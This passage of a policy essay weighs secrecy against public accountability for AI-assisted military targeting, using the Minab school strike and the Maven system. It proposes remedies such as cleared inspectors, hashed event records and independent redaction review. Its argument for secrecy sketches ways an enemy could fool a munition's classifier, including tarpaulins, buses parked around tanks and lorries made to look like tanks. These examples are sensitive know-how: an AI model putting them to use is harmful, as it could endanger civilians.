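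Answers to three questions would do more to settle the matter than either label: whether the software scores people whom no analyst has listed, whether the military has attacked anyone it first noticed through that score, and what the analyst had to check before approving the attack. Applied to 37,000 people, the reported 10% error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes, but nobody outside the military knows how officers drew the sample they checked, or whether they counted a police officer as an error.

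### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. The munition's file contains several details that an enemy could exploit, including that striped tarpaulins hide tanks. Suppose a tarpaulin cuts the share of tanks flagged in open country from 90% to 15%. An enemy with ten tanks who read the file could cheaply reduce the expected number flagged from nine to 1.5 by covering them. The force using the munition might then turn to artillery, which could endanger more civilians than the munition did.

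Publishing the limits meant to protect civilians could endanger them. The reviewer allowed no more than nine civilian vehicles for each armoured one. An enemy who knew this could protect every tank from the munition by parking ten buses around it. The file also records how to get a lorry classified as a tank, which an enemy could use to provoke a strike on civilians and film it.

Intelligence sources also need protection, because a provenance note saying that an informant last saw a building in use on a particular Tuesday could identify that person to anyone who knows who was there. Details that reveal little individually can also be sensitive in combination. The dates of 500 satellite pictures, for example, could show an enemy when nobody is watching.

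These arguments are much stronger for keeping a weapon's operating envelope and its sources secret than for withholding an account of one mistake. Iran already knows that the building in Minab was a school, and the press has reported that the American database was out of date. An enemy who finds a burnt-out excavator can work out that the munition misidentifies excavators as tanks.

The Pentagon also discusses Maven openly when it chooses to. Klare recounts that two weeks after the strike, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a conference held by Maven's manufacturer how the system had combined radar signals, imagery and communications in Iran, and how it generated options for attack. CSIS notes that government and industry have been sharing more about the platform than ever, including video demonstrations. If that information is safe to publish, it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit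 from learning whether Maven recommended a particular building.

### Partial remedies

| Remedy | If nobody made the record | If the force withholds it | If outsiders cannot understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing whether AI was used | Helps, if staff must log it at the time | Reveals a little | Does not help |
| Cleared inspectors | They can report the gap | They can read everything | Helps, if they include engineers |
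| Closed hearings | Officials may admit the gap | Helps legislators only | Helps if experts can attend |
| Redacted findings | Does not help | Reveals part | Helps, if the text is plain |
| Delayed release | Does not help | Reveals it eventually | Does not help |

An enemy learns almost nothing from a bare statement that AI was used, and soon the public won't learn much from it either, because it will be true of most strikes. A more useful disclosure would answer a few fixed questions. For the suspected headquarters in the earlier example, it might read: "Software proposed this building. The newest picture was seven months old. One analyst checked it. No warnings were overridden." This reveals nothing about informants or error rates, though a force worried about revealing its satellite coverage could replace the exact age with "over six months". Someone would still have to verify the answers,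 since "one analyst checked it" could describe three minutes of work or three hours.

Inspectors with security clearance could do that. They could also rerun Maven to see whether the old database entry alone put the school on the list. The Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation is a partial precedent. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA documents in a building the agency controlled, and in 2014 the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages. While the staff worked, CIA officers searched computers the agency had set aside for the committee. Inspectors of a targeting system should therefore work on a copy the force can't monitor or change.

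The public would still have to take the inspectors' word for what they saw. The force could reduce how much trust this requires by publishing a hash of the event record within a day of a strike. Anyone given the record years later could then confirm that nobody had altered it since. The force should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise an enemy could guess the contents of a short record and check the guesses against the hash. The hash can't prove that the record was accurate or complete to begin with.

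Closed hearings are quicker to arrange than inspections, and legislators can ask follow-up questions that a written report does not answer. But few legislators can judge whether an answer about a model's error rate makes sense, and their technical advisers may lack clearance. A closed hearing can also silence critics, because a legislator who learns something there may no longer be free to say it in public. Closed hearings therefore work best as a step towards a public document.

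The senators' request for an unclassified account of Minab was modest, and the Kunduz report suggests that the Pentagon could meet it. But if Central Command chooses the redactions, it could remove the passage on relying too much on AI by claiming that it describes "targeting methods", and readers would not know what they had missed. An independent reviewer should be able to overrule such cuts, and each cut should be labelled with its reason, such as "identifies a source".

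Delaying publication works well for information that loses its value to an enemy over time, such as a drone's position on a certain night. It works less well for a model's weaknesses, because later versions may share them. If version 5 of the munition's classifier was trained on most of the same pictures as version 4.2, it may still miss tanks under striped tarpaulins, and publishing the old test results would then reveal a weakness in the new weapon. Before releasing those results, engineers should test whether the new version has the same weakness and withhold only the entries where it does.

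A delay in publishing a strike report also needs a fixed end date, set before anyone knows the findings. The date could be two years after the strike, unless an independent reviewer extends it. A promise to release the Minab report "when it's time" allows the Pentagon to withhold it for as long as it likes. During the delay, the force must preserve the logs and the software version so that others can check the report when it is published.
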